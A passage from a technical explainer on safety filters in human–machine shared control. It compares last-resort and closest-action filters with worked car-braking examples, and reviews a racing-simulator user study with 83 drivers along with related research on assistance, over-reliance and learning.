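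The argument fails outside the safe set. When the car is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, its safety value is −2 m. Full braking scores −2 m, and every other action scores less. With γ = 0.7, the condition requires a score of at least −1.4 m, which no action reaches, because multiplying a negative value by 0.7 raises the threshold above the best possible score. The appendix of the racing paper states the existence result for every state, but the step from V(x) to γ · V(x) holds only when V(x) is not negative. The 2026 paper states the result only for the safe set.

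Some barrier functions help a robot that has left the set h describes, because the condition then requires h to rise, which draws the robot back. This works when h describes a cautious subset of the safe set, since a state just outside the subset may still be recoverable. According to the 2026 paper, the property is no longer useful when h describes the whole safe set, because no policy can guarantee safety outside it.

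A filter also needs a rule for when no action is safe. Nakamura and colleagues then apply the fallback's action. This is also sensible for the car at 8 m, which can't avoid the wall but will hit it more slowly if it brakes.

Using a learned critic preserves only part of the guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues compute V(x) as the critic's score for the fallback's action. If that score is positive, the fallback passes automatically, because any positive number exceeds 70 percent of itself. The filter will therefore always find an action while the critic rates the state as safe, even if the critic is badly trained. But the critic may score the next state below zero, and its score for the current state may be wrong.

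### A driver who keeps accelerating

The formulas look alike on a single step. They come apart when a driver insists. Suppose the driver starts 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s and asks for +2 m/s² in every one-second step. Each filter has the exact safety value, and each entry is the acceleration that the car actually gets, in m/s²:

| Filter | 1st second | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | State after four seconds |
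|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-resort, checks the state | +2 | +2 | −5 | – | Crashed at 11.7 m/s |
| Last-resort, checks the command | +2 | −5 | −5 | +2 | 2 m away, moving at 4 m/s |
| Closest action, γ = 0 | +2 | −2.8 | −5 | −5 | Stopped exactly at the wall |
| Closest action, γ = 0.7 | −1.7 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.8 | 5.3 m away, moving at 2.3 m/s |

After the first second of acceleration, the car is 19 m from the wall at 12 m/s, with a safety value of 4.6 m. The state-checking filter therefore allows another second of acceleration. The car is then 6 m from the wall at 14 m/s and would need 19.6 m to stop.

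The command-checking filter refuses the second request and brakes fully for two seconds. By then the car has slowed to 2 m/s with 5 m to go, and one more second of acceleration would leave 0.4 m to spare. The filter therefore returns control to the driver, who accelerates, and a second later it brakes fully again. This chatter makes last-resort filters unpleasant, and it occurs here even though the safety value is perfect and the driver never changes the command. The 2026 paper reports the same behaviour on a simulated four-legged robot that took commands from an automated controller while a trained adversary pushed its body. The switching was so frequent that the robot made no meaningful progress.

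With γ = 0, the closest-action filter initially brakes at 2.8 m/s², while the last-resort filter brakes at 5 m/s². But 2.8 m/s² is the least braking that keeps the car inside the safe set, so it uses up the whole reserve at once, and after that only full braking can keep it there. With γ = 0.7, the driver loses the first second of acceleration, but the braking never exceeds about 2.1 m/s².

### Choosing the retention factor

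With an exact safety value, every γ from 0 to just under 1 keeps the robot safe, so designers can choose γ to suit the operator. Oh and colleagues first chose it by feel. In a trial among themselves, 0.7 gave a strong sense of control and felt smooth, so they used it for the whole user study.

They also tested the choice of γ with an automated driver, the overtaking policy from the critic's training, which raced one opponent for ten minutes at each of ten values from 0 to 0.9. As γ rose, the drive became smoother, with less jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and smaller changes in the applied controls from one step to the next. But the applied commands also moved further from the policy's. The researchers rescaled all three measures to run from 0 to 1 and added them with equal weight, and 0.7 again came out as a good compromise.

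The agreement is reassuring but weaker than it looks. The total counts smoothness twice and closeness to the driver's command once, so anyone who cared more about closeness would pick a smaller γ. The policy also doesn't adapt to the filter, whereas a person whom the filter keeps slowing down may start to brake earlier or push harder.

A smaller simulation test by Nakamura and colleagues is compatible with the racing study, although its average correction fell as γ rose. They filtered an automated policy that steered a car between two round obstacles and, unfiltered, avoided them in only 41 percent of runs. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.95 reduced the average correction from 1.3 to 1.1, on a scale where commands run from −2 to 2, and the filtered car never hit anything at either setting. Nakamura and colleagues averaged only the moments when the filter changed the command, while the racing study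 also included the moments when it did nothing. Both results are possible because a higher γ makes corrections smaller but more frequent. Corrections varied so much within each setting that the difference of 0.2 is only weak evidence. With a critic trained on an abrupt safe-or-failed margin, the average correction was 1.3 at both values of γ.

The number also means little without the length of a step. A car that holds its speed v loses v · Δt of safety value in a step of Δt seconds, so the filter first objects when V falls below

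v · Δt / (1 − γ)

At 10 m/s with γ = 0.7, that distance is 33 m for one-second steps but only 1.1 m for steps of a thirtieth of a second. The filter with the shorter steps would start to brake 11.1 m from the wall, about a tenth of a second before a last-resort filter. At 30 steps a second, γ would have to be about 0.988 to preserve 70 percent of the safety value each second. These figures don't carry over to the race car, which differs from this car in many ways, notably that each of its actions shifts the pedals only a little. But "early" intervention can mean a few seconds early or a few hundredths of a second early, depending on γ and the step length, which papers tend to report in different places.

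Nakamura and colleagues add a second setting, the buffer ε, which moves the edge. Their condition is Q(x,u) − ε ≥ γ · (V(x) − ε). With ε = 2 m, the car would treat a point 2 m in front of the wall as the wall. γ controls how gradually the filter slows the approach, and ε controls how much room remains at the end of it.

### Searching along a line

With a barrier function derived by hand, a computer can often find the closest allowed action exactly. If the equations of motion are linear in the controls, the barrier function's safety condition divides the possible actions along a flat surface, and the standard method of quadratic programming finds the nearest point on the allowed side. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, put such a filter on a real car while a human driver deliberately drifted it. In their simulations,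 the calculation took 39 microseconds on average.

This shortcut doesn't work with a neural critic, because the actions that pass can form a region of any shape, possibly in several pieces. Filters therefore generate many candidates, score them all at once on a graphics card, and keep the closest one that passes.

The racing filter takes its candidates from a single line. At each step it computes the fallback policy's action and spaces 2,000 candidates between that and the driver's:

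u = (1 − w) · u_human + w · π_safe(x), with w from 0 to 1

It applies the candidate with the smallest machine share w that meets the condition. This is the blending formula again, but w now depends on the critic rather than on a guess about the person's goal.

Oh and colleagues had tried searching the whole space of steering, throttle and brake, but the safety results were unsatisfactory. A likely reason is that a wide search is more likely to find unsafe actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. Suppose the critic overrates one unsafe action in a thousand. Among thousands of candidates spread around the driver's command, a few of these overrated actions will lie close to it, and the search will choose one of them over safe actions further away. Searching only along the line covers less of the space, so it encounters fewer such errors. The line also leads towards an action that a separate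 network has learned to choose for safety, and Oh and colleagues credit this extra information with making up for errors in the critic.

However, the filter no longer finds the closest safe action. Suppose steering and braking are each on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver's command is (0, 0), the fallback action is (1, 1), and an action is safe if braking is at least 0.4. The closest safe action is (0, 0.4), which is 0.4 away from the driver's command and leaves the steering unchanged. The first safe point on the line from the driver's command to the fallback action is (0.4, 0.4), which is 0.57 away and changes the steering even though safety doesn't require it.

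The loss can be worse when there are two ways to avoid an obstacle. Suppose a post stands straight ahead, and the car clears it by steering at least 0.3 to either side. The driver steers 0.2 to the left, and the fallback would steer fully right. Steering another 0.1 to the left would be enough, but that action isn't on the line from the driver's action to the fallback. The first safe point on the line is 0.3 to the right, so the filter would reverse the driver's choice of side, with a correction five times as large as necessary.

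d’Oleire Uquillas describes the filter's output as "the closest safe action", which is true of the formula. What the drivers in the study felt was the closest safe action on one line, and the fallback policy determined where that line went.

Nakamura and colleagues search more widely, though an automated policy gives the commands. Their robot arm has seven controls: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The 7,600 candidate actions form 19 groups of 400. One group follows the same kind of line as the racing filter. Others shift only the hand's movement towards the fallback's action, only its rotation, or only one direction of movement. Some groups reduce a movement to zero, and others start from the fallback's action and restore one component of the original command. In the example with steering and braking, a group that varied only the braking would have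 found (0, 0.4).

More candidates also give the critic more chances to be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also changed the training, taking half of the recorded experience from the task policy whose commands the filter would later check. This is harder with human drivers, who would first have to drive to produce training data for the critic.

### What counts as close

The formula measures closeness in the units of the controls, so the designer has to choose how to weigh one control against another. Oh and colleagues put steering, throttle and brake on the same scale and add the squared differences. A change of 0.3 in steering therefore counts as much as a change of 0.3 in braking, even if the two feel different to the driver. Each action shifts the controls from their current position, so tiny corrections made every thirtieth of a second can add up to a large brake movement within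 one second.

A common refinement gives each control a weight:

w₁ · (difference in steering)² + w₂ · (difference in braking)²

Suppose the filter could make a command safe by changing either the steering by 0.4 or the braking by 0.5. If the squared changes have equal weight, it changes the steering, since 0.16 is less than 0.25. If the designer gives steering four times the weight, the values become 0.64 and 0.25, and the filter changes the braking instead.

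Dallas and colleagues need weights in any case, because their two controls, the rate of steering and the rate of change of the drive torque, have different units. A third weight penalises a slack variable, the amount by which the filter may miss the safety condition. The slack ensures that the calculation always has a solution. The correction can still be large. In one simulation, a scripted driver started a drift with far too much power. The filter cut the torque by up to 678 of the 856 newton-metres requested, and its steering correction at one point equalled almost two full turns of the steering wheel.

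For the racing filter, weights in the distance measure would make no difference. Every candidate on the line is some fraction w of the way from the driver's action to the fallback's. Changing the weights changes the length of the line but not the order of the points on it, so the smallest passing w stays the same. The direction of the correction comes entirely from the fallback policy, which was not trained to stay close to the driver. An engineer who wanted the filter to change the steering less would have to change the search rather than the distance measure.

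Another option is to let the filter change only some of the controls. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) built a filter that changes only the steering and tested it in a real vehicle with a human driver, as described in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*. The driver keeps full control of the speed and always knows which control the filter can change. But the safety value must then assume the same restriction. If the critic learned that hard braking can rescue the car, but the filter isn't allowed to brake, the critic will rate as safe some states from which the filter cannot recover.

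No choice of weights captures what the operator is trying to do. When a driver pulls out to overtake, a slight steering correction may prevent the manoeuvre, while the driver may hardly notice a firmer braking correction. On a straight with nobody near, the reverse could easily be true.

### Softer ways of switching

Some filters intervene as late as the last-resort filter but change the command less. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a "smooth least restrictive" filter, which waits until the safety value reaches zero and then applies the action closest to the command among those that stop the value from falling further. Oh and colleagues treat this filter as the case γ = 0 of their own, and their test with the automated driver suggests that it doesn't best balance smoothness and closeness to the command.

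Choosing the closest safe action helps more when fewer controls affect safety at the edge of the safe set. For the car in front of the wall, only full braking stops the safety value from falling, so the driver feels the same jolt as before. But if steering doesn't affect the stopping distance, the driver can still steer, whereas an ordinary last-resort filter would take over both the steering and the brakes.

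The gradual mixing that Cao and colleagues use for learning programs works along the same line as the racing filter's search, but it replaces the 2,000 candidates with a formula. They assume that safety changes in a straight line between the proposed action and the safe one. Leaving out the allowance they make for the learner's random exploration, the safe controller's share is

w = (required score − score of the command) / (score of the safe action − score of the command)

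For the car with γ = 0.7, the formula gives (14 − 4.6)/(20 − 4.6) = 0.61, so the mixture brakes at 2.3 m/s², harder than the exact answer of 1.7 m/s². This happens because the car's score between the two actions lies above the straight line joining their scores. If it lay below the line, the formula would give too little braking. In either case, the robot can carry out the mixture if each control has only a lower and an upper limit, because any point between two permitted actions is also permitted. The mixture may still be unsafe, as the example of the post in the road showed.

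Another option is to keep the hard switch and regulate how often it happens. *Physical AI* lists what safe switching requires, including enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and in the switch itself, and rules for returning control that avoid excessive switching. One such rule would return control only when the safety value is well above the level that triggered the takeover. In the table, the driver regained control with a reserve of 4.6 m and had used up 4.2 m of it a second later. A rule requiring a reserve of 5 m before returning control would have brought the car to a standstill instead.

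These methods all correct only the current step, so a series of small corrections can add up to an unwanted path. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in automatic controllers. A controller that would reach its goal unaided can circle endlessly or stop in front of an obstacle once a barrier filter corrects it. The paper proposes tuning the controller and filter together, which removed some of these stopping points in simulated obstacle avoidance. A human operator can't be tuned this way, but can steer around an obstacle after noticing that the robot has stopped in front of it.

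## The racing study with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues had 83 people drive in their simulator because an automated driver cannot report whether a correction feels like help or interference. They call this the first systematic study of how human operators and safety filters interact. Broad, Murphey and Argall had already tested a command-blocking system with 20 people, so the claim is safest if limited to filters with a learned critic on a machine as complicated as a race car.

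### Three groups and three sessions

The participants were university volunteers who drove in Assetto Corsa, the simulator in which the critic had trained. D’Oleire Uquillas describes it as popular with serious drivers because it puts realism ahead of fun. They drove among rival cars on a simulated Silverstone, the circuit that hosts the British Grand Prix. Racing is a demanding test because drivers want to get as close to the limit as they can, so a filter can slow them down by intervening much too early or let them slide off the track by intervening too late.

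The researchers assigned 29 participants to drive with the human-centered safety filter (HCSF), 29 with a last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. Both filters used the same critic, so a difference between those two groups should come from the intervention rule and not from a better estimate of danger. The study used the version of the last-resort filter that checks only the current state, which is a rather weak baseline.

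Everyone drove three sessions of 5, 10 and 5 minutes, and the filters ran only in the second. The first session measured how well each person drove alone, and the last measured how they drove once the filter was off. People also get better at a racing game by playing it, and the unassisted group made it possible to separate that improvement from the effect of a filter.

The group that drove without a safety filter also served as a control for placebo effects, since people who expect help may rate their drive more favorably. Its members answered the same questions as everyone else, including how robust they found the filter. They could probably guess that nothing was helping them if they kept sliding off the track.

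Whenever the HCSF changed a command, arrows on the screen showed how much it had changed the steering, throttle and brake. No group drove with the HCSF but without the arrows, so the study cannot show how much of the drivers' sense of control came from gentle corrections and how much came from seeing them.

### What the researchers measured

The measure of safety was failures per minute. Oh and colleagues also counted departures from the track and collisions separately.

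The study measured interference by the size of the input modification, which is the distance between the driver's command and the command the car carried out. If the filter shifts the steering by 0.3 and the brake by 0.4 and leaves the throttle alone, the modification is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A moment without intervention counts as zero.

Two further measures, jerk and the squared change in the applied controls between consecutive time steps, describe how rough the drive was. A filter that repeatedly slams on and releases the brakes does badly on both.

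The questionnaire covered robustness, agency (the feeling of being in control), smoothness, satisfaction, trust, predictability and competence. It had two items for each quality, because anyone can misread a single question. If participants' answers to the two items tend to agree, the average of the two probably measures something real.

### What changed when the filters were on

The table compares the HCSF group with the other two groups in the 10-minute session. A difference is "significant" if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when the groups did not differ.

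| Measure | HCSF compared with no filter | HCSF compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Significantly lower | Lower, not significant |
| Collisions per minute | No significant difference | Lower, not significant |
| Jerk | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Change in controls between steps | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Rated robustness | Significantly higher | Higher, not significant |
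| Rated agency | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Rated smoothness | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Rated satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The HCSF intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3 percent of the time, compared with 19.7 percent) but changed the commands less, with an average modification of 0.184 compared with 0.305. If those averages include the moments without intervention, as the researchers' histogram does, the average change during an intervention was about 0.6 for the HCSF and about 1.5 for the last-resort filter.

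This is the tradeoff the closest-action filter makes in theory, and people preferred it. Three minutes of help in every ten is still a lot, even if most of the corrections are small.

The two percentages also come from different groups of drivers, who could adapt to their filter. A driver who has felt the car brake hard by itself may slow down before the next corner, which lowers the last-resort filter's share. A driver with a gentle filter may rely on it. The experiment measured each filter together with how people drove with it, which is what matters in practice, but the intervention rules alone do not account for the gap between 30.3 and 19.7 percent.

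Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the smoother ride. The HCSF's condition introduces corrections gradually, whereas the last-resort filter switches in abruptly. The HCSF also starts from the driver's command, and people move their hands and feet fairly smoothly.

### Failures and collisions

The study's firmest result is that the filter kept failures close to zero for each of the 29 drivers in the HCSF group, even though they differed in skill and the critic had never trained with a human at the controls.

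The comparison with the last-resort filter is much less informative. The HCSF group had fewer failures of both kinds, but chance could explain the difference. Failures were too rare for 29 people driving for ten minutes each to show which filter is safer. Suppose one filter let through a failure every 50 minutes and the other every 100 minutes. Over 290 minutes, the first group would have about six failures and the second about three, and a gap of that size often arises by chance. The data don't suggest that gentler intervention reduces safety, but a small reduction would not be detectable in a sample this size.

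The HCSF group did not have significantly fewer collisions, even compared with drivers who had no filter. The HCSF group had few failures of any kind, so the unassisted drivers presumably didn't collide very often either, or a handful of them caused most of the collisions. The fall in total failures must then come largely from fewer cars leaving the track. That would make sense, because a car can leave the track at any time but can only collide when another car is nearby.

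Part of Oh and colleagues' explanation is that they trained the critic without modelling opponents that try to cause a crash.

The 2026 follow-up by Oh and colleagues may offer a middle way between ignoring hostile rivals and treating every rival as hostile. Its filter scores each action by the worst result that any disturbance within a stated limit could produce, then applies the closest action that passes. For racing, the designer would have to limit what a rival is assumed to do, for example to drifting half a metre sideways, because the filter would leave no room to pass a rival that might do anything. Oh and colleagues tested the filter on an automated controller, so their results can't show whether racing drivers would tolerate the extra caution.

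### Control, comfort and trust

According to the study's abstract, the HCSF improves safety and satisfaction "without compromising human agency or comfort". The statistics don't quite support the claim about agency and comfort. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness, though their ratings did not differ significantly from the HCSF group's. A non-significant difference is not evidence of no difference, particularly in groups this small. If the filter lowered drivers' sense of control by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards, a standard test with groups of 29 and 25 would miss it more often than not.

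It is hard to show that assistance is harmless for the same reason. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, a 2025 paper on guiding a robot through a maze, aims to test whether its controller "does not decrease" the user's perception of being in control. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to set the largest acceptable decrease in advance, then show that the true decrease is probably smaller.

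The evidence that the HCSF feels better than the last-resort filter is much stronger, because the questionnaire answers match the recordings. Drivers felt more in control with the HCSF, and the recordings show that it changed their commands less. They also found the drive smoother, which fits the lower jerk recorded.

The unassisted group had complete control of the car but was less satisfied than the HCSF group. People seem willing to give up control in small amounts if it keeps them on the track. Alternatively, driving well may have put people in a good mood, which led them to rate everything more kindly. The two explanations are hard to separate because the filter causes both the good driving and the mood.

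Safety ratings are particularly suspect. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), people used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot, with and without assistance. One of the older assistance methods had about the same collision rate as direct control but a much lower safety rating. Being overruled may feel dangerous even when it isn't. So the HCSF drivers' confidence in their filter matters mainly because the failure counts support it.

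The results for trust, predictability and competence are weaker. d'Oleire Uquillas describes them as "trending" in the HCSF's favour. The predictability result is weak evidence even of a trend, because the scale had a reliability of 0.175 and researchers usually want at least 0.7. By the usual formula for a two-item scale, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between the two answers, so the items measured almost unrelated things and their average has no clear meaning. This is unfortunate because the case against last-resort filters rests partly on automation surprise, and predictability is the rating closest to it.

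Averages can also hide disagreement between people. In the virtual-reality study by Guler and colleagues, some participants preferred no assistance and others preferred assistance with a barrier filter. The racing study used the same retention factor for everyone. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* fits such settings to the individual. Its software learns from a user's demonstrations when the corrective force should begin and how strong it should be, while the structure of the barrier condition stays fixed. A similar method might suit drivers, although how a person drives in a demonstration may differ from how they would like the filter to behave.

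### Twenty minutes in a simulator

The drivers used the filter with the same track, cars and physics that its critic had trained on. The study therefore tests how people respond to a filter whose critic is about as good as it will ever be, but not how they would respond to one that is often wrong.

The simulator did not move. In a real car, the driver would feel every correction, which might widen the HCSF's advantage over abrupt braking but would also make its frequent small corrections harder to ignore. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, added hills and fields of grass to the scenery to give a better sense of speed, because people in a fixed simulator cannot feel acceleration. A simulated crash also causes no injury or damage, so drivers may take chances they would never take on a real track, and may resent a filter that stops them.

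University volunteers on one circuit are a narrow sample, and 10 minutes with a filter is short. People may stop noticing the corrections after a week, or grow tired of them.

Researchers still have good reason to accept simulators, because a fair comparison needs a group without protection, and some of those people will crash. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* moved its user study into simulation because its researchers worried about letting novices control a real robot unaided.

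*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) tested assistance on a real legged robot. Each operator walked the robot to two targets, once alone and once with a planner that included a barrier function. With assistance, operators had to do less and the robot kept as much distance from obstacles as before, but the study found no statistically significant gain in safety. The operators were careful and could see the robot clearly, so there were few collisions for the planner to prevent. The researchers then used simulation, where they could control how irrational the operator was.

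Follow-up work has so far mostly applied learned filters to automated systems. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), for example, describes the HCSF as a way to steer an automated task policy while changing its actions as little as possible. An automated policy has no sense of agency to protect, so the racing study remains the main evidence on how a learned closest-action filter feels to the person it corrects.

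### Whether protected drivers take more risks

In the last session, when everyone drove unassisted, Oh and colleagues saw a sign of over-reliance on the filter, but it was not statistically significant. It could be noise, or it could be a real effect that 5 minutes of driving was too short to establish. Older research on steering assistance gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

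Drivers who feel protected may drive faster and so lose some of the added safety. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, tested this with 24 people in a simulator. Participants chose their own speed as they drove a 1.8 m wide car along a curved lane 2.2 m wide, marked out with cones. When the steering wheel guided them continuously towards the middle of the lane, they drove about 7 km/h faster than without guidance. Two other designs improved lane-keeping over manual driving with no significant rise in speed. One weakened the guidance at high speeds, and the other guided the driver only when the car was about to stray too far from the middle.

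The second of those designs is encouraging for safety filters, though it resembles them only loosely, in that both leave good commands alone. The HCSF was active for 30 percent of the session. It controlled the throttle and brake as well as the steering, so a driver can learn quite quickly that the car will slow itself for corners.

Harder driving affects safety only if the critic is imperfect. A perfect critic's guarantee holds even for a reckless driver, so failures per minute could stay near zero however hard people drove. If an imperfect critic has an error at the edge of the safe set, the error may go unnoticed for years with a careful driver, who seldom reaches the edge, but a driver who relies on the filter to brake gets there on every lap and will eventually encounter it.

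How early a system intervenes also affects what happens when it stops. *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?* compared continuous steering guidance with guidance that acts only outside a tolerance band. Thirty-two people drove five trials, one of them without guidance, and towards the end of each trial the researchers switched the guidance off without warning. Both types prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept people closer to the middle of the lane, and they were more satisfied with it than with a simple band. But their steering was briefly disturbed after continuous guidance was switched off, which did not happen with the band. If this carries over to racing, the early corrections that make the HCSF pleasant could also make it harder for drivers to cope if it suddenly switches off.

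### Whether protected drivers learn less

A driver who does worse after the filter goes off may have learned less while it was on. Suppose a novice keeps the throttle down too long before a hairpin. Without a filter, the car slides off and the mistake is obvious. If the filter slows the car enough to get round, the novice may conclude that the braking point was fine. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of attribution, because people may be unable to tell their own inputs from the machine's corrections. The HCSF's arrows supply the missing information, though a driver in the middle of a corner may not have enough attention to spare to use it.

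Shen and colleagues measured how assistance affected learning with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each drove 8 laps alone, then 25 training laps, then another 8 alone after a ten-minute break. One group trained without help. Another trained with full steering assistance, in which the motor on the wheel cancelled the driver's force and steered for them. The third started with full assistance, which faded to none over the training laps, and faded faster for drivers who scored well. The machine controlled the speed for everyone.

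| Training | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5 | 68.0 |
| Full assistance | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| Fading assistance | 49.6 | 86.8 |

With full assistance, drivers' training scores reached about 95 out of 100, but most of the difference from the self-practice group disappeared once the assistance was removed. Both groups improved by about 24 points. The fading group improved by 37 points and completed all its final laps, but it had also started slightly higher, though not significantly.

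Full assistance of this kind intervenes much more than a safety filter. The driver can sit back and let the wheel turn. With the HCSF, the driver still has to steer around the track, and the filter corrects only what the critic rates as too risky. The result is best read as describing the extreme of full assistance, with a filter somewhere between that and no assistance.

Srivastava and colleagues studied blended assistance, in which the machine had 80 percent of the control. Three of them, Gopinath, Sumner and Rosman, had also worked on the racing filter. The team recruited 60 people, half for racing and half for parallel parking, and split each half into three groups. In the racing task, everyone drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more laps alone. People who practised with blending had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone,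 but improved their lap times less.

The third group practised with a method designed to teach. It estimates, for each state, how much better a learner does with help than without. A wide gap marks a situation the learner has not mastered but could learn, such as a tight turn at a speed they can almost handle. The method nudges the learner towards such situations and then reduces the machine's share of control there. This group's lap times improved about five times as much as the blending group's, with similarly few collisions. Drivers who practised alone improved their lap times the most, but they gained less than the third group in smoothness and in closeness to an expert's line.

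The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were only ten people in a group and each drove two practice laps. But as in Shen and colleagues' study, assistance did less harm to learning when it withdrew at the right moments.

Designers could use a closest-action filter's existing γ setting in this way, starting a novice at a high value and lowering it as the driver improves, so that corrections begin later and later. Even at γ = 0, though, the filter would still prevent the crash, so the driver would never learn what the car does after an uncorrected mistake. That may be acceptable for someone who will always drive with the filter, but a racing student needs some laps with it switched off, preferably in a simulator.

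## Fewer interventions, and interventions that let the task finish

A learner who improves should get less help, which can mean that the assistant intervenes later, changes the commands by a smaller amount, or intervenes less often. Researchers who write about minimal intervention may mean any of these, and a design that does well on one can do badly on the others.

### Late, small or rare

Suppose a robot will reach a post in four seconds and must have moved 1 m to the side by then. The operator isn't steering. Once a second, an assistant can change the robot's sideways speed by up to 0.4 m/s, and an early change has more time to take effect. Each row of this table moves the robot exactly 1 m, and the entries are changes in sideways speed in m/s:

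| Aim | 4 s before the post | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene as late as possible | – | – | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Keep every correction small | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Intervene as rarely as possible | 0.25 | – | – | – |

If the assistant waits, the operator gets two seconds of uninterrupted control, followed by a correction four times as large as any in the second row. A single correction is enough only if the assistant makes it at least three seconds ahead, when the operator might have been about to steer anyway. So an assistant that tries to keep interventions rare needs some forecast of what the operator will do.

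The first two rows correspond to the last-resort filter and the closest-action filter. Neither counts its interventions.

### Testing 10,000 commands on a learned model

A filter can also look for the smallest change without a safety critic. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, used recorded data to learn a model of how a machine moves. At every step, their software does the following:

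1. It spreads about 10,000 candidate commands evenly over the range of the controls.
2. It predicts where each command would take the machine over a short period if the operator kept applying it.
3. It discards the commands whose predicted paths include a failure.
4. It applies the remaining command that is closest to the operator's.

The model describes the machine with more quantities than the usual state contains, chosen so that a single matrix multiplication predicts the next step. A graphics card can do this for many commands at once, and the card used in the study checked between 600,000 and a million paths a second.

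Twenty people tried the system on a simulated balancing robot and a simulated race car. Their only task was to keep the robot upright or the car on the road. With assistance, they completed significantly more trials without failing. They also preferred having it and reported little frustration. Some deliberately drove at the edge of safety to test the system, although they had been much more cautious without it.

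Broad and colleagues acknowledge that the second step sometimes makes the filter reject safe commands, because people don't hold one command for long. If the car is 30 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the driver can safely hold that speed for one more second and then brake. But the filter rejects the command because its model holds the speed for three seconds and predicts that the car will reach the wall.

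A filter that predicts too short a time ahead can allow an unsafe command. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. If it is 45 m from a wall and holds its speed for one second, it will be 25 m away and unable to stop in time. A one-second prediction shows no collision, so the filter allows the command.

### Critics that score the task

Broad and colleagues left the task out on purpose because, they argue, assistants built around a task frustrate people whose goal is hard to predict and fail when there is no goal. But some operators need more than protection from crashes. A novice who can't land a spacecraft in a video game gains little from a filter that keeps it hovering safely.

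In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a critic on the task itself, using the game Lunar Lander. The critic estimates the total future reward after each action. The reward includes penalties for speed and tilt, a large bonus for landing between two flags and a large penalty for crashing. The program isn't told where the flags are, so it has to learn to infer the pilot's destination from the pilot's command, which it receives as an input.

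Write Q_task(x,u) for the critic's score, and Q_best and Q_worst for the highest and lowest scores available in the current state. The assistant picks the action most similar to the pilot's among those that satisfy

Q_task(x,u) − Q_worst ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_best − Q_worst)

The tolerance α ranges from 0, where only the best-scoring action passes, to 1, where the pilot always has full control. The rule is very similar to the closest-action filter, but the critic measures progress as well as danger.

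Twelve people flew 30 landings alone and 30 with the assistant, with α set to 0.6 while they were pressing a key. With the assistant, every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. The human and assistant together also succeeded more often than the assistant alone, but they crashed more often too. Participants found the assistant somewhat inconsistent and thought it stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

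Four people then flew a real quadrotor and had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. For this trial, Reddy and colleagues gave the pilot full control whenever a key was down and the assistant full control otherwise. People turned the camera towards the object, then mostly let the assistant fly to the pad. Because the pilot and the assistant took turns, the trial provides little evidence about how small corrections feel.

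In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) built an assistant that estimates the user's goal and starts helping while it is still uncertain. People finished tasks faster and with less input than with a standard blending method, but they gave the assistant mixed ratings because the added speed came with less control.

### Putting a price on interventions

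Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, treat the number of interventions as a measure of what assistance costs the user. They propose three ways to limit it:

- A budget allows the assistant a fixed number of overrides per episode. Each override uses up one, and when none are left, every command from the pilot goes through.
- A fixed penalty p reduces the assistant's reward each time it overrides the pilot during training. It learns to intervene only when the expected gain is larger than p.
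- An adjustable penalty starts from a target rate c, such as 0.1 for one step in ten. After each training step, the program changes p to p + η · (I − c), where η is a small constant and I is 1 if the assistant intervened and 0 if it didn't.

With c = 0.1, every intervention raises the adjustable penalty by 0.9η, and every step without one lowers it by 0.1η. The penalty therefore stays level on average only if the assistant intervenes in one step out of ten.

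Tan and colleagues tested their methods on programs that imitate flawed players of Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros., not on people. The fixed penalty worked best. In Super Mario, it achieved nearly the best possible score while overriding about 21 percent of actions. The override budget did very badly with a simulated pilot that reacted late, because that pilot's flights lasted longer and used up the budget.

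The adjustable penalty was supposed to let a user set a target for how often the assistant takes control, such as no more than 10% of the time. In practice, the assistant intervened often regardless of the target. The target is only a soft limit, so the assistant will exceed it if it gains enough from intervening.

An intervention budget is unsuitable for a safety filter. If the filter may intervene only 50 times, the 51st dangerous command passes, and the safety guarantee fails when a reckless operator needs it. A penalty p on each intervention has a milder form of the same problem, since a large enough p makes allowing some failures worthwhile.

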